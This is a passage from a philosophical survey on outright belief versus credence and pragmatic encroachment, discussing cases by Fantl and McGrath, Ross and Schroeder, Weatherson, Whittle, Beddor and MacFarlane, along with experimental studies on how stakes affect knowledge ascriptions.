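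Beddor claims only that unsettled beliefs make the threshold view easier to defend, not that the view is correct. They don't help it account for people who are highly confident but still withhold belief. Williamson describes Lottie, who has one of 10,000 lottery tickets and a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose, but cautiously takes no view on whether it will. Jurors may do something similar when they find the evidence of guilt very strong but keep an open mind until they have heard the closing speeches. If Abby believes with a credence of 0.9 and Lottie doesn't with 0.9999, no single threshold can count Abby as believing and Lottie as not. A defender of the threshold view could say that different standards apply to the two women. But the contrast makes sense even when the same speaker describes both women together, so it may be simpler to insist that Lottie does believe her ticket will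 lose, even if she tells herself she doesn't.

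## Whether belief depends on what is at stake

Beddor lets the threshold for belief vary with the conversation. Ganson keeps belief tied to action by letting the threshold vary with the decision a person faces, so the ticket holder loses her belief when she gets the offer and regains it afterwards. Other philosophers think that high stakes take away a person's justification or knowledge, whether or not she goes on believing. Both ideas draw support from pairs of cases in which two people have the same evidence but different amounts to lose.

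### The train to Foxboro

In an example from Fantl and McGrath, a man is waiting in Boston for a train to Providence, where he will visit friends. To keep a dull conversation going, he asks another passenger whether the train makes all the little stops, such as Foxboro, though he hardly cares about the answer. The passenger says it does, and that he was told so when he bought his ticket. The man believes him and seems to have good enough evidence to know that the train stops in Foxboro.

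Now imagine a woman whose career depends on reaching Foxboro quickly. Her own train leaves in two hours and will get her there just in time. She overhears the same conversation about a train that leaves in fifteen minutes. She thinks the passenger may have misunderstood the answer, or the ticket-seller the question, so she goes to check. Intuitively, a stranger's casual remark isn't enough for her to know where the train stops.

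If both intuitions are correct, two people can have the same evidence for a claim even though only one of them is justified in believing it. This contradicts evidentialism, the view that people with the same evidence are equally justified. Fantl and McGrath instead defend a form of pragmatic encroachment, the view that what is at stake for a person affects whether their belief is epistemically justified or counts as knowledge. This is surprising because the importance of a woman's appointment is not evidence about where a train stops.

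Evidentialists can explain the intuitions differently. Richard Foley distinguishes epistemically rational belief, which aims only at accuracy, from responsible belief, which also takes account of a person's other goals. The two travellers may be equally rational, although the woman would be irresponsible not to check. Keith Lehrer suggests that someone in her position may know the answer but should be cautious about saying so because so much depends on it.

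Fantl and McGrath admit that intuitions alone can't rule out such replies, so they rely on the principle that knowledge makes action rational. They extend it with an example from the card game Hearts. A player holds the ace and the two of diamonds. She doesn't know which will be better to play if someone leads diamonds, but the ace is the wiser choice because she can probably get rid of it safely early in the game. Once she knows that someone has led diamonds, she should prefer to play the ace. In general, if a person knows *p*, and it is rational for her to prefer one option to another given *p*, then it is rational for her to prefer it in fact. The woman should prefer boarding straight away to checking first, given that the train stops in Foxboro. But she should in fact prefer to check, so she doesn't know that it stops there.

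### Almond butter or peanut butter

Ross and Schroeder use two cases about sandwiches. Hannah puts three sandwiches in the fridge and tells Sarah that the peanut butter one is on the left, the tuna in the middle and the almond butter on the right. In the case they call Low, Sarah's friend Almira, who has no allergies, asks for almond butter. Sarah tells her it is on the right. This seems fine, because Sarah knows which sandwich is which.

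In High, the guest is Sarah's nephew Algernon, and peanut butter would kill him. He slightly prefers almond butter to tuna. Sarah can recognise the tuna sandwich by sight but can't tell the almond butter sandwich from the peanut butter one, so she gives him the tuna. It is natural to say she doesn't know the sandwich on the right is almond butter, although Hannah told her the same thing as in Low. If Algernon's death would be a million times worse than his having to eat tuna, Sarah would need a credence above 0.999999 that the sandwich on the right is almond butter to give it to him.

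Both judgments fit what Ross and Schroeder call the Knowledge Action Principle, which says that a person knows *p* only if it would be rational for her to act as if *p* in the choice she faces. They assume for the sake of argument that the principle is true and ask what could explain it. Sarah should presumably be equally confident about the sandwich in both cases, so it is unclear how her nephew's allergy could affect whether she is justified in having an outright belief about it.

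### A moving threshold or a default

Ganson's account, Weatherson's 2005 account and, on one reading, Fantl and McGrath's later book all offer an explanation. On each of them, to believe *p* is to have a credence in *p* high enough to make it rational to act as if *p* in the relevant choices. Knowing *p* requires being justified in believing it, and so in having a credence that high. Anyone who knows *p* can therefore rationally act as if *p*. Sarah's justified credence is the same in both cases, but it is high enough to count as belief only in Low.

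Ross and Schroeder derive the principle instead from their own account, on which belief is a default disposition to treat something as true. They need one further assumption. If having an attitude essentially involves being disposed to do something in certain circumstances, then a person in those circumstances is justified in actively having the attitude only if it is rational for her to do that thing. For example, if preferring tea to coffee involves being disposed to choose tea, then someone choosing between them is justified in actively preferring tea only if it is rational for her to choose it. The derivation then runs as follows:

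1. If *p* is relevant to a person's choice, believing *p* essentially involves being disposed to treat *p* as true when she reasons about that choice.
2. So if *p* is relevant and she is justified in actively believing it, it is rational for her to treat *p* as true.
3. If she knows *p*, she is justified in actively believing it.
4. If it is rational for her to treat *p* as true, it is rational for her to act as if *p*.
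5. So if *p* is relevant and she knows it, it is rational for her to act as if *p*.
6. If it is not rational for her to act as if *p*, then her best option is different from what it would be on the supposition that *p*, so *p* is relevant.
7. So if it is not rational for her to act as if *p*, she does not know *p*.

The assumption about attitudes is open to doubt. The walker in Soter's comparison is justified in fearing the growling dog, but running from it may be the worst thing she could do. Ross and Schroeder could answer that the disposition to run isn't essential to fear. But then the disposition to treat something as true may not be essential to belief either, as Abby's belief about her terminal suggests.

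### Beliefs that come and go

Since both explanations yield the principle, Ross and Schroeder compare them on other grounds. They think a moving threshold conflicts with several obvious facts about belief, including that a false belief is always a mistake. Fantl and McGrath object to a fixed threshold on the grounds that someone with a high credence has taken no stand. Ross and Schroeder argue that this objection applies equally to a moving threshold.

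They also argue that a rational person's beliefs should be stable. Suppose Sarah is eating alone and has no allergies. She prefers almond butter to tuna by as much as she prefers tuna to peanut butter. If her credence that the almond butter sandwich is on the right is 0.99, she should take that one. Now suppose her preference for almond butter over tuna slowly fades and nothing else changes. When it falls below 1/99 of her preference for tuna over peanut butter, she should take the tuna instead. On a moving-threshold account, she then stops believing that the sandwich on the right is almond butter. It is hard to accept that she could lose a belief about what is in her fridge merely because she likes almond butter less.

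Weatherson answers with the example of Stella, who won't bet her life that steel is stronger than Styrofoam to win a penny. Suppose she still believes that steel is stronger. She also believes that if it is, she will gain a penny by betting and lose nothing. If she puts these beliefs together, she will believe that she will gain a penny and lose nothing by betting. Weatherson finds it easier to accept that she has lost her belief about steel than that she rationally refuses a penny she wants and believes she can get without losing anything.

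Ross and Schroeder can reply that Stella never draws the conclusion, because the danger stops her from using her belief as a premise. Weatherson thinks she should still have a default disposition to draw it, but defaults can be overridden, and this seems to be the sort of case in which one would be. His argument is stronger against someone who says that Stella draws the conclusion but still refuses to bet.

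Moving thresholds also cause problems for claims that make no difference to anyone's choices. One example is the claim that Salvador Dalí's moustache, when he painted *The Persistence of Memory*, was twice as wide as Cleopatra's nose was long when she met Mark Antony. Supposing this true changes none of your decisions, so it is rational for you to act as if it is true, whatever your credence in it. You would therefore count as believing both the claim and its negation.

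Weatherson's 2005 account avoided this result by also requiring a credence above 0.5. Ross and Schroeder object that this is too low. Someone who knows that an American penny has a 0.5005 chance of landing heads surely doesn't have to take a view on whether the next one tossed by a Lithuanian xylophonist will land heads. They also describe three claims about Dalí's moustache: the number of hairs in its left half isn't divisible by three, the number in its right half isn't either, and at least one of the two numbers is. The first two each have a probability of about 2/3. If the numbers are independent, the third has a probability of 1 − 4/9, or 5/9. Weatherson's account would then allow a person to rationally believe all three, although they plainly contradict one another. Weatherson now accepts that a credence above 0.5 isn't enough for belief, even about things that make no difference to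 a person's decisions.

Another problem, which Weatherson traces to Hawthorne, arises when two options are equally good. David is choosing between two identical cans of chickpeas and assumes neither has expired. If he supposes the left-hand can is definitely fresh, it becomes very slightly the better choice, because the other might not be. On Weatherson's old account, David therefore doesn't believe the left-hand can is fresh. Weatherson now says that David keeps the belief as long as he is only asking which can to take, not which has the higher expected utility.

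### Fifty dollars and the Battle of Agincourt

Sarah's fading taste for almond butter shows that a belief can be too risky to act on even when little is at stake. In *Interests*, Weatherson (2024) bases his argument for pragmatic encroachment on this point. His example is a quiz called the Red-Blue game, in which the player sees two sentences, one in red and one in blue. She picks a colour and says whether the sentence in that colour is true. She wins $50 if she is right and nothing otherwise.

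Anisa read in a reliable book last night that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415, which is correct. In her game, the red sentence is "Two plus two equals four" and the blue one is "The Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415." She has two sensible choices:

| | Battle was in 1415 | Battle was not in 1415 |
|---|---|---|
| Say that the red sentence is true | $50 | $50 |
| Say that the blue sentence is true | $50 | nothing |

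Anisa picks blue and wins. Her choice still seems irrational, since she took a small risk for no possible gain. Weatherson divides the possible explanations into four families:

- Sceptical theories deny that Anisa ever knew the date, however reliable her book was.
- Epistemicist theories hold that she knows the date and that picking blue is perfectly rational.
- Pragmatist theories hold that she knew the date last night but doesn't know it while she is playing.
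- Orthodox theories hold that she knows the date throughout and that picking blue is irrational anyway.

He thinks that most philosophers who write about such cases are orthodox. To argue against them, he imagines a bet that gives a baby one second of joy if the battle was in 1415 and condemns all of humanity to eternal misery if it wasn't. A sensible woman called Chamari turns it down. If she knows the date, she can say that the battle was in 1415. But to explain why she turned down the bet, she has to say that it might not have been. She is then saying that the battle was in 1415 but might not have been, which sounds incoherent.

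This is a good argument about knowledge, but it is weaker against the claim that Chamari still believes the battle was in 1415. "I believe it was in 1415, but it might not have been" sounds as natural as Abby's remark to her taxi driver. An orthodox philosopher could also deny that Chamari should state the date flatly when so much depends on it. Weatherson replies that if knowing something doesn't entitle a person to say it, it is unclear what would.

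He also gives a formula for when a risk is worth taking. Let *G* be what a person gains by acting as if *p* when *p* is true, and *L* what she loses by doing so when *p* is false. If Pr(*p*) is the probability of *p*, she should act as if *p* only when

Pr(*p*) ÷ (1 − Pr(*p*)) > *L* ÷ *G*

The right-hand side is large when the possible loss is large, but also when the possible gain is tiny. Darja, for example, can win $50 by giving the date of Franz Ferdinand's assassination, and the rules allow her to look it up first. If avoiding the effort of looking it up is worth five cents to her, *G* is $0.05 and *L* is $49.95, so she should check unless she is more than 99.9% sure. Weatherson concludes that she doesn't know the date, even if she remembers it correctly from a good book.

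The formula has an odd consequence for the lottery ticket. The odds that the ticket will lose are 999,999 to 1. If someone offers the holder a dollar for it, *L* ÷ *G* is 499,999, so she can act as if it will lose. If the offer is a cent, *L* ÷ *G* is 49,999,999, and she can't. On an account like Ganson's, she therefore believes that her ticket will lose when offered a dollar but stops believing it when offered a cent. She would lose nearly the same amount in either case by selling a winning ticket, so she stops believing because the offer is smaller.

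Weatherson thinks that questions a person is merely curious about can have the same effect. Suppose she is asking exactly how probable *p* is, and the answer is less than 1. If she supposed that *p* was true, the answer would be 1. Since the supposition changes her answer, she doesn't know *p* while she is considering the question. This would explain why it seems wrong to reason from "the chance that I will lose is 0.999999" to "I will lose". Weatherson sets a similar condition on belief, so a ticket holder who is thinking about the exact odds doesn't believe that she will lose, even if nobody has made her an offer. But this also implies that nobody can believe something while judging it exactly 90% likely, though people often seem to do so.

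### The man who never adjusts

Weatherson's character Stubbie is the stubborn man who takes his street directory hiking. He also uses the simplest supply and demand graphs to forecast whole economies, and he relies on what he has read in history books however long the odds. He knows that he ought to be more flexible. Weatherson holds that Stubbie really has these beliefs, though he ought to set them aside. If the threshold for belief moves with the stakes, however, Stubbie wouldn't count as believing the things he stakes so much on, because his credence in them is too low to make his choices rational.

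Even Stubbie might waver if the prize in the Red-Blue game were $50,000. Weatherson says the shock would merely cause him to lose a belief. But when ordinary people stop taking something for granted, Weatherson thinks the change in their interests is itself a change in what they believe, because the change is easy to reverse, predictable and unemotional. These reasons are weak, since the shrinking of pupils in bright light is all three, and the light is still only a cause. Weatherson says he is much less confident of this view about ordinary people than of most of his others. His argument about Anisa doesn't depend on it, since it requires only that she ought to give up her belief about the date while she plays.

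What a person should believe may also depend on what she thinks is at stake. Weatherson (2024), in *Rationality*, describes Coraline, who is offered a bet that wins her a dollar if the Battle of Agincourt was in 1415 and otherwise loses her the number of dollars written on a slip in an envelope. The slip says a billion. She has seen it but is somehow convinced that it says ten, and she accepts the bet. Accepting is irrational because her belief about the envelope is irrational. Weatherson concludes that her belief about the battle is rational and true but isn't knowledge.

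He adds that people can't consciously consider whether to drop each belief, because doing so already calls the belief into doubt. They need a kind of vigilance that makes them drop it when a mistake would be too harmful or when checking is easy enough.

### Rachel's summer

If beliefs disappear when a decision makes them risky, it is puzzling that people get them back so easily. Whittle (2012), in *Belief, Information and Reasoning*, gives the example of Rachel, who would love to go on safari next summer. She checks her bank balance and expected earnings and concludes that she will be staying in the United States. Later, she thinks that she could go if she won the lottery, and she buys a ticket. She can't be relying on her earlier conclusion when she buys it, because that conclusion implies that the ticket won't win. But when a friend calls that evening to ask whether she will be around next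 summer, she says yes at once, without going back over her finances.

Whittle uses the case to argue that two plausible ideas conflict. The first is that people store information about the world by having beliefs, and the second is that they are willing to reason from what they believe. In the deli, Rachel isn't willing to reason from the claim that she will be in the United States, so by the second idea she no longer believes it. The first idea then implies that she has lost the information, but she still has it, since she uses it to answer her friend.

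His solution is to distinguish two kinds of belief. At any time, a person has ruled out some possibilities and is taking only some seriously. She has an information belief, or I-belief, in whatever is true in every possibility she has not ruled out. She has a reasoning belief, or R-belief, in whatever is true in all of those possibilities that she is also taking seriously. When Rachel checks her finances, she rules out paying for a safari from her salary, but she doesn't rule out winning the lottery, because she isn't thinking about it. So she has an R-belief that she will be in the United States, but no I-belief. In the deli she starts to take winning seriously, and the R-belief disappears. She retains what she learned about her finances, so the R-belief returns when she stops thinking about the lottery.

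Whittle uses a variation on the case to show that it can't be explained simply by a threshold for belief that rises for every claim when Rachel is in the deli. In the variation, Rachel wants to go on safari with a guide called Miriam, and in the deli she relies on the claim that Miriam is still a guide. Miriam may well have changed jobs, so Rachel is less sure of this than she is that she will be in the United States next summer. No single threshold could count the less certain claim as a belief and exclude the more certain one. Whittle acknowledges that this doesn't defeat accounts like Weatherson's, on which the credence needed depends on what each claim would change, but he objects that they need complicated repairs to avoid attributing contradictory beliefs to people.

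The proposal also needs amending, because for almost anything a person believes, some bet would make her unwilling to rely on it. An example is a bet that pays a penny if the belief is true and brings eternal torture if it is false. Whittle suggests that such a bet makes her temporarily take seriously a possibility she had ruled out. But if possibilities can return in this way, it is less clear what ruling them out achieved.

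The ticket holder also differs from Rachel. Rachel's finances gave her real information about next summer, and she still has that information in the deli. The holder has only the odds, which don't rule out a win. If she has an R-belief that her ticket will lose, she has it only because she isn't taking the possibility of winning seriously. When the offer makes her consider that possibility, she still knows the odds but has no stored belief that she will lose.

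### What people say when the stakes rise

Philosophers have often assumed that most people would agree with them about cases like the trains, and experimenters have usually tested this with a story about a bank. Bob and his wife want to deposit some money on a Friday, but the queues are long. Bob says he knows the bank will be open on Saturday, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In one version the deposit can wait, while in the other the couple will be in serious trouble if they don't deposit the money before Monday.

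*Knowledge, Stakes, and Mistakes* (2015) describes two waves of research. Three studies from 2010 cast doubt on the idea that stakes affect whether people attribute knowledge, while two from 2012 seemed to support it. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (2017), Rose, Machery and colleagues gave the bank story to 4,504 people at nineteen sites in sixteen countries, and analysed the answers of the 3,530 who had understood how important the deposit was. When little was at stake, 85% said that Bob's claim to know was true, compared with 82% when a lot was at stake. Because some participants might have been describing how things seemed to Bob, the researchers also asked whether he knew or only thought he knew. In response, 63% said that he knew when little was at stake, and 58% when a lot was at stake.

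These differences are statistically significant but tiny. Three sites showed a significant effect on the first question, and two others showed one on the second. Most participants thought that Bob knew even when he had a great deal to lose, which counts against the view that the Knowledge Action Principle is part of common sense. However, none of the questions asked whether Bob ought to join the queue. Participants who thought it reasonable for him to come back on Saturday could say that he knew without contradicting the principle.

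Ángel Pinillos instead asked people how many times a student would have to proofread a paper before he knew that it contained no typos. They gave higher numbers when more depended on the paper. In a study described in *Advances in Experimental Epistemology*, Pinillos and Shawn Simpson also found that people required more evidence for knowledge when a mistake could let someone hijack a plane than when it would only leave a nice man in an economy seat. But asking how often someone "has to" check may lead people to think about how careful he should be rather than about what he knows.

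Porter and colleagues, in *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, used both methods with 17 populations in 11 countries. Stakes affected participants' answers when they were asked how much evidence a person would need in order to know something, but not when they were told what evidence she had and asked whether she knew. The researchers conclude that people's beliefs about when to attribute knowledge don't match how they actually attribute it.

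Dinges and Zakkou (2021), in *Much at stake in knowledge*, tried a third method. Participants imagined saying that they knew something, such as that the bank would be open. They then learned that the stakes were high, received evidence against their claim, or learned nothing relevant. Finally, they said whether they stood by their claim to know. The percentages who took it back were:

| Story | Nothing relevant | High stakes | Contrary evidence |
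|---|---|---|---|
| The bank will be open | 9.8% | 48% | 96.1% |
| The paper has no typing errors | 5.9% | 24% | 58% |

In *The Stakes Effect*, Shurakov (2025) repeated the bank experiment with native English speakers from the United States and Britain and analysed 600 responses. Higher stakes again made people more likely to withdraw their claim. The effect persisted in a further experiment where participants first said whether they agreed with the claim to know.

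These effects are much larger than those in the earlier bank studies, but they don't show that people think high stakes destroy knowledge. As Lehrer suggested, someone may become reluctant to say that she knows something without thinking that she has stopped knowing it. High stakes might also make people less confident, so that they withdraw a claim they no longer fully believe.

In another version of Shurakov's first experiment, participants said that someone else knew the bank would be open, and then learned that they themselves had a lot to lose. They too became more likely to withdraw the claim. Fantl, McGrath and Weatherson can't easily explain this, because they hold that what a person knows depends on her own situation, and the other person's situation hadn't changed. The result fits better with contextualism, on which the standard for calling something knowledge depends on the speaker's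 situation.

These experiments all concern knowledge, and people may treat belief differently. Someone who takes back "I know the bank will be open" can still say "I believe it will be" and join the queue anyway.

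## What guides action if belief does not

Someone who believes the bank will be open on Saturday but queues on Friday is not acting on her belief, so something else must make her choice rational. The same is true of the ticket holder if she believes her ticket will lose. Philosophers have proposed that people should act on their credences, on what they know, or on what is certain. Each proposal implies that the holder should keep her ticket, but for a different reason, and the proposals have different implications for people who seem to know something and still check it.

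### Credence alone

In *Belief: What is it Good for?*, MacFarlane (2023) describes Sam, whose lunch is across a ditch spanned by a narrow board. Sam believes he can walk along the board without falling. He should cross if the ditch is shallow, but if it is a hundred metres deep, he should go without lunch, even though he is just as hungry and still believes he would get across.

To show what makes the difference, MacFarlane gives getting lunch a utility of 1, missing it −1, falling into the shallow ditch −1 and falling into the chasm −1,000. The expected utilities are then:

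| | Shallow ditch | Deep chasm |
|---|---|---|
| Cross, with a credence of 0.99 in getting across | 0.98 | −9.01 |
| Cross, with a credence of 0.999 | 0.998 | −0.001 |
| Stay put | −1 | −1 |

If Sam's credence that he would make it across is 0.99, he should cross only the shallow ditch, but if it is 0.999, he should cross either one. He believes in both cases that he would make it, so his belief doesn't determine what he should do.

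One could reply that Sam also believes he is 1% likely to fall, and that this belief explains why he should stay put. MacFarlane answers that this belief may be merely a credence. If it is more than that, only people with a concept of probability can have it, but crossing the chasm could be just as irrational for someone without that concept.

If credences and desires settle what Sam should do, outright belief seems to add nothing. The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey wrote in 1970 that Ramsey had "sucked the marrow out of the ordinary notion" of belief and used it to feed a better one. Jeffrey hoped the ordinary notion still held something of value, but he had not clearly seen it.

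In *The Irrelevance of Belief to Rational Action* (1986), Patrick Maher considered two ways belief might matter to a decision. A believer might act as if what she believes is true, or as if its probability is above some threshold. Neither helps the ticket holder. If she acts as if her ticket will lose, she sells it for a cent. If she goes only by her chance of losing being above 0.99, she can conclude that the ticket is worth less than $5,000, but not whether to accept a cent for it. She can work that out directly from her credence of 0.999999 that it will lose.

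In his dissertation, *Rationality and Belief* (1984), Maher argues that beliefs matter only to a person's purely cognitive goals, and that the most rational belief is the one that best serves those goals on average. On this view, a historian might accept a theory because it advances her understanding, even if she would never bet on it. According to Lance's *Subjective Probability and Acceptance*, Maher and Mark Kaplan exclude belief from decisions but still use it to assess theories and claims to knowledge, whereas Jeffrey comes close to denying that belief exists or matters.

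However, calculation takes effort, as Renzo's case showed, so even by the standards of decision theory it can be rational for a man who believes it will rain to pick up his umbrella without calculating. This doesn't support letting belief guide the ticket holder, though, because her calculation takes a single multiplication.

### Knowledge as a licence

Hawthorne and Stanley start from the way people criticise one another. In one example, Hannah and Sarah have a restaurant reservation and little time. Hannah follows a hunch down a street instead of asking for directions, and the street turns out to be the wrong one. Sarah can naturally complain that Hannah shouldn't have gone that way, since she didn't know the restaurant was there. In another example, a head chef tells an assistant to take a cake out of the oven when it is done. The assistant is at fault if he takes it out without knowing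 that it is done, even if it is.

They propose that a person should treat *p* as a reason for acting only if she knows *p*. If she knows it, she may treat it as a reason in any choice where her best option depends on whether *p* is true. Unlike Fantl and McGrath's principle, which concerns what a person should do, this rule also covers why she does it. Suppose an operation is worth the risk, and a doctor performs it because she tells herself that the patient will not die. She does the right thing for a bad reason.

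The ticket holder does not know that she will lose, so she may not use losing as a reason to sell. She doesn't know that she will win either, so she needs some other reason to keep the ticket. Hawthorne and Stanley answer that people can know chances. The holder knows that she has one chance in a million of winning $500,000, and that is reason enough to refuse to sell the ticket for a cent. They also point out that knowing a chance can lead to a different action than knowing the outcome. A woman who knows that rain is fairly likely takes an umbrella on her walk, while one who knows that it will rain stays at home.

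Hawthorne and Stanley accept decision theory's claim that a rational person maximises expected utility, but they want the probabilities to depend on what she knows, not on how confident she feels. Suppose a man knows that he turned off the coffee pot but becomes anxious about it after leaving the house. His credence has fallen, and if he acts on it, he may have to turn back. Hawthorne and Stanley think he should keep going, though they would excuse him for returning.

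Acting on chances raises a difficulty. If a driver knows that the restaurant is on the left, his reason for turning left is a fact about the restaurant. If he knows only that it is probably on the left, his reason seems to be a fact about his own evidence. It would be strange if people acted on facts about the world when they had knowledge and on facts about themselves when they did not. Hawthorne and Stanley reply that the driver could act on the facts that make it likely the restaurant is on the left, for example that three of the five people he asked pointed that way.

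MacFarlane objects that a few such facts are never enough. If the driver also knew that those three people wanted to mislead him, turning left would be irrational. So the driver must add that he has no evidence that they do, which is again a fact about his evidence. The objection is fair, but the ticket holder can largely avoid it, because the size of the lottery and the number of prizes are facts about the lottery, not about her.

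### The surgeon's notes

A case by Jessica Brown, which Beddor quotes, suggests that knowing something may not be enough to justify acting on it. A student is spending the day with a surgeon. In the morning, the surgeon examines a patient with a diseased left kidney and decides to remove it that afternoon. Later, when the patient is anaesthetised on the table, the student sees the surgeon reading the patient's notes. He asks a nurse whether the surgeon even knows which kidney to remove. The nurse replies that of course the surgeon knows, but that she shouldn't operate before checking, because removing the wrong kidney would be terrible.

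If the nurse is right, the surgeon knows that the left kidney is diseased but should not yet rely on this. Vollet (2024) describes cases like this as a strong and well-known objection to the claim that knowing something is enough to justify relying on it.

Defenders of pragmatic encroachment reply that the nurse is wrong. They say the surgeon may have known in the morning which kidney was diseased, but she no longer knows when she is about to cut, because the stakes are so high. She knows again once she has read the notes. On this view, the case is not an exception to the rule that people may rely on what they know, but its defenders still have to explain why the nurse's remark sounds so natural.

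Baron Reed's example of Hugo raises the same issue. In an experiment, Hugo gets a jellybean for each correct answer about Roman history and a painful shock for each wrong one, but he may stay silent. When the experimenter asks whether Caesar was born in 100 BC, Hugo stays silent. He might later explain that he knew the answer but wasn't absolutely sure and didn't want a shock. Fantl and McGrath point out that he could just as well say he was very confident but didn't know. Beddor, in *Certainty in Action*, accepts that both remarks sound fine, because "know" is vague. But Hugo's silence seems sensible even when we choose to say that he knew.

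Beddor puts more weight on a case with low stakes, which he adapts from Blake Roeber. Someone is filling in a survey to win a keychain with a bottle opener. In each question she has to pick a true statement, and one pair is:

- Boethius wrote *The Consolation of Philosophy*.
- Either 1 = 1 or Boethius wrote *The Consolation of Philosophy*.

She knows that both statements are true, but she should pick the longer one because it can't be false and the shorter one could be. A bottle opener is too small a stake to take away her knowledge of Boethius, so Beddor concludes that she knows the shorter statement but shouldn't rely on it.

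This argument works against anyone who thinks that only high stakes can make someone lose knowledge, but not against Weatherson, whose quiz about the Battle of Agincourt has the same structure. As he does with Anisa, he can say that the woman doesn't know who wrote the book while she is choosing between the two statements. It is debatable whether that is more believable than Beddor's conclusion.

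If credence guides action, we can work out what the surgeon should do without deciding whether she knows which kidney to remove. Suppose that removing the wrong one would be ten million times worse than spending a minute checking the notes. She should then check unless her credence that she has the right kidney is above 0.9999999, and few people are that sure of anything they remember from a busy morning.

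### Certainty as a licence

Beddor concludes that people may rely on something only if it is certain. He distinguishes psychological certainty, which is having the highest possible confidence in something, from epistemic certainty, which something has for a person when her evidence permits her to be that confident. His argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who relies on *p* is psychologically certain of it. If she has doubts, she is relying only on something like "*p* is very likely".
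2. So she may rely on *p* only if she may be psychologically certain of it.
3. She may be psychologically certain of *p* only if *p* is epistemically certain for her.

The surgeon should therefore read the notes even if she knows which kidney is diseased, because what she knows isn't certain. Everyday criticism can also appeal to certainty. Brown imagines a parent telling a teenager who missed the last bus that he shouldn't have left the party so late, since he didn't know *for sure* that there would be a bus.

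The argument requires certainty to be more than knowledge. Beddor supports this with the example of a student who has not revised for an oral exam and doubts all his answers, but gets every one right. The examiner might say that the student knew the answers after all, but not that he was certain of them. "Lena knows for certain that the car will start" also seems to be a stronger claim than "Lena knows that the car will start".

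One worry is that almost nothing is certain. Peter Unger argued in 1975 that "certain" is like "flat". On his view, a surface is flat only if nothing could be flatter, so no pavement is flat. David Lewis replied that the standard changes with the conversation, so a cyclist can correctly call a pavement flat. Beddor takes the same approach to certainty. A woman driving to a shop can ordinarily be certain that it is open. If she starts to wonder whether it closed early, she can be certain only that it is very probably open. That may still be a good reason to drive on. If it isn't, she should phone first.

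If the only relevant possibilities are those a person has thought of, a careless surgeon who never considers that she might be mistaken could be entitled to operate without checking. She has to check if every possibility that would change her decision is relevant, but she must then work out what would change her decision before she can tell what is certain. Beddor says that attention normally makes a possibility relevant, but he doesn't claim that this is a complete account.

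Beddor rejects the view that people can rely on a claim without being certain of it, as long as relying on it would lead them to the right choice. In his example, Mindy has good evidence that the chance of snow tomorrow is only 1%. Someone offers her a bet that pays a million dollars if it snows and costs her a penny if it doesn't. She should take the bet, since its expected value is about $10,000, and relying on the claim that it will snow would also lead her to take it. But it would be absurd for her to take it on the grounds that it will snow, when her reason should be the 1% chance.

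The ticket holder is in the opposite position, because she should refuse an offer that she would accept if she were sure of losing. She can rely on the fact that her chance of winning is one in a million, because that is certain, but it isn't certain that her ticket will lose. The certainty rule therefore gives her the same reason for keeping the ticket as Hawthorne and Stanley do.

Both rules also restrict her everyday planning. Beddor thinks nothing can be certain for a person unless she is at least in a position to know it. If she can't know from the odds that she will lose, she may not rely on losing even when she plans her budget, only on the claim that she will almost certainly lose. This makes no difference to the budget, but it means her outright belief guides neither decision.

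### Taking something for granted

Another approach lets her assume that her ticket will lose when she makes one decision but not the other. L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman distinguished belief from acceptance, the policy of taking something for granted for a particular purpose. For Cohen, believing *p* is being disposed to feel that *p* is true, while accepting *p* is adopting a policy of using it as a premise. Bratman stressed that people can choose what to accept for practical reasons and can accept something in one context but not in another. They can't choose their beliefs this way.

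An example from the economist John Harsanyi, which MacFarlane quotes, shows how acceptance varies with a person's purpose. For years, Harsanyi might assume in minor matters that his neighbor owns the house next door, although he has little evidence for it. If he then considers buying the house, he can no longer take this for granted, because he could lose a lot of money by paying the wrong person.

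People can accept what they don't believe, as a lawyer does when she assumes her client is innocent. In *Rational action without knowledge*, Gao (2017) argues that scientists may properly reason from a theory they believe is false if it is a good enough approximation. An engineer can use Newton's laws to design a bridge. Beddor would say that the engineer is really relying on the claim that Newton's laws are approximately true, which she does believe. That seems right about the engineer, but it is less plausible for the lawyer, who may not believe her client is even close to innocent.

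People can also believe what they don't accept. Hawthorne and Stanley imagine a man who is so anxious about dirt that he believes his hands are dirty even after washing them. Because he knows he has this anxiety, he ignores the belief. Gao adds that it can be unreasonable for a scientist to reason from a theory even when she knows it is true. An engineer, for example, may know that relativity is more accurate than Newton's laws, but using it would make her calculations harder without making her bridge any safer.

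The ticket holder can therefore believe all along that her ticket will lose, accept this when she plans her budget, and stop accepting it when someone offers her a cent for the ticket. This account describes her behaviour well, but it doesn't explain how she should decide what to accept. She can't simply accept whatever she believes, because she would then sell the ticket.

Credence seems to be needed here too. MacFarlane makes this point against both Ross and Schroeder and Keith Frankish, who regards outright belief as a policy of using something as a premise. If Sam has a policy of assuming that he can cross the board, something has to make him drop it when he sees the chasm. MacFarlane thinks this would have to be a change in expected utility. He compares Sam's credences to a parent who lets a teenager drive but saves herself little effort, because she has to watch the road in case she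 needs to take over.

Perhaps a rougher alarm would be enough to prompt Sam to think harder when he needs to. Robert Nozick suggested that people switch from beliefs to credences when the stakes rise, and Sam can see that a chasm is dangerous without calculating anything. MacFarlane replies that how bad a fall is depends partly on the chance of surviving it, so Sam needs credences even to judge the stakes. But a frightened glance down could alert him before he has worked out that chance.

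### Belief and giving reasons

MacFarlane himself thinks belief has a different purpose, and he begins with emotions. Suppose a man has always heard from several sources that his ancestors grew rich by enslaving people, and he is ashamed of it. Someone offers him a bet that pays a dollar if this is true and costs him $100 if it isn't. He can reasonably refuse unless his credence is above about 0.99. But he must believe that his ancestors did it, since otherwise he couldn't be ashamed of it. The philosopher David Owens uses this connection with emotion to explain what belief is for.

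MacFarlane finds it hard to accept that belief exists only for the sake of a few emotions. He argues that people need reasons to feel shame or resentment, and that reasons are facts. To believe *p* is, roughly, to treat *p* as a fact that could count as a reason for something. This would explain why a false belief is wrong even when the evidence for it was excellent. It would also explain why doubt does not simply weaken a reason. If a woman regards the cold as a strong reason to wear a coat and then begins to doubt that it is cold, she stops treating the cold as a reason, though she may still wear the coat because it is probably cold.

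Indignation works in the same way. Buchak points out that someone who believes, with a credence of 0.99, that a person stole a chocolate bar will feel a little indignant. If her credence that he robbed a hungry orphan is only 0.2, she should feel no indignation about it, even though that crime is so much worse that the blame he deserves, weighted by probability, is greater.

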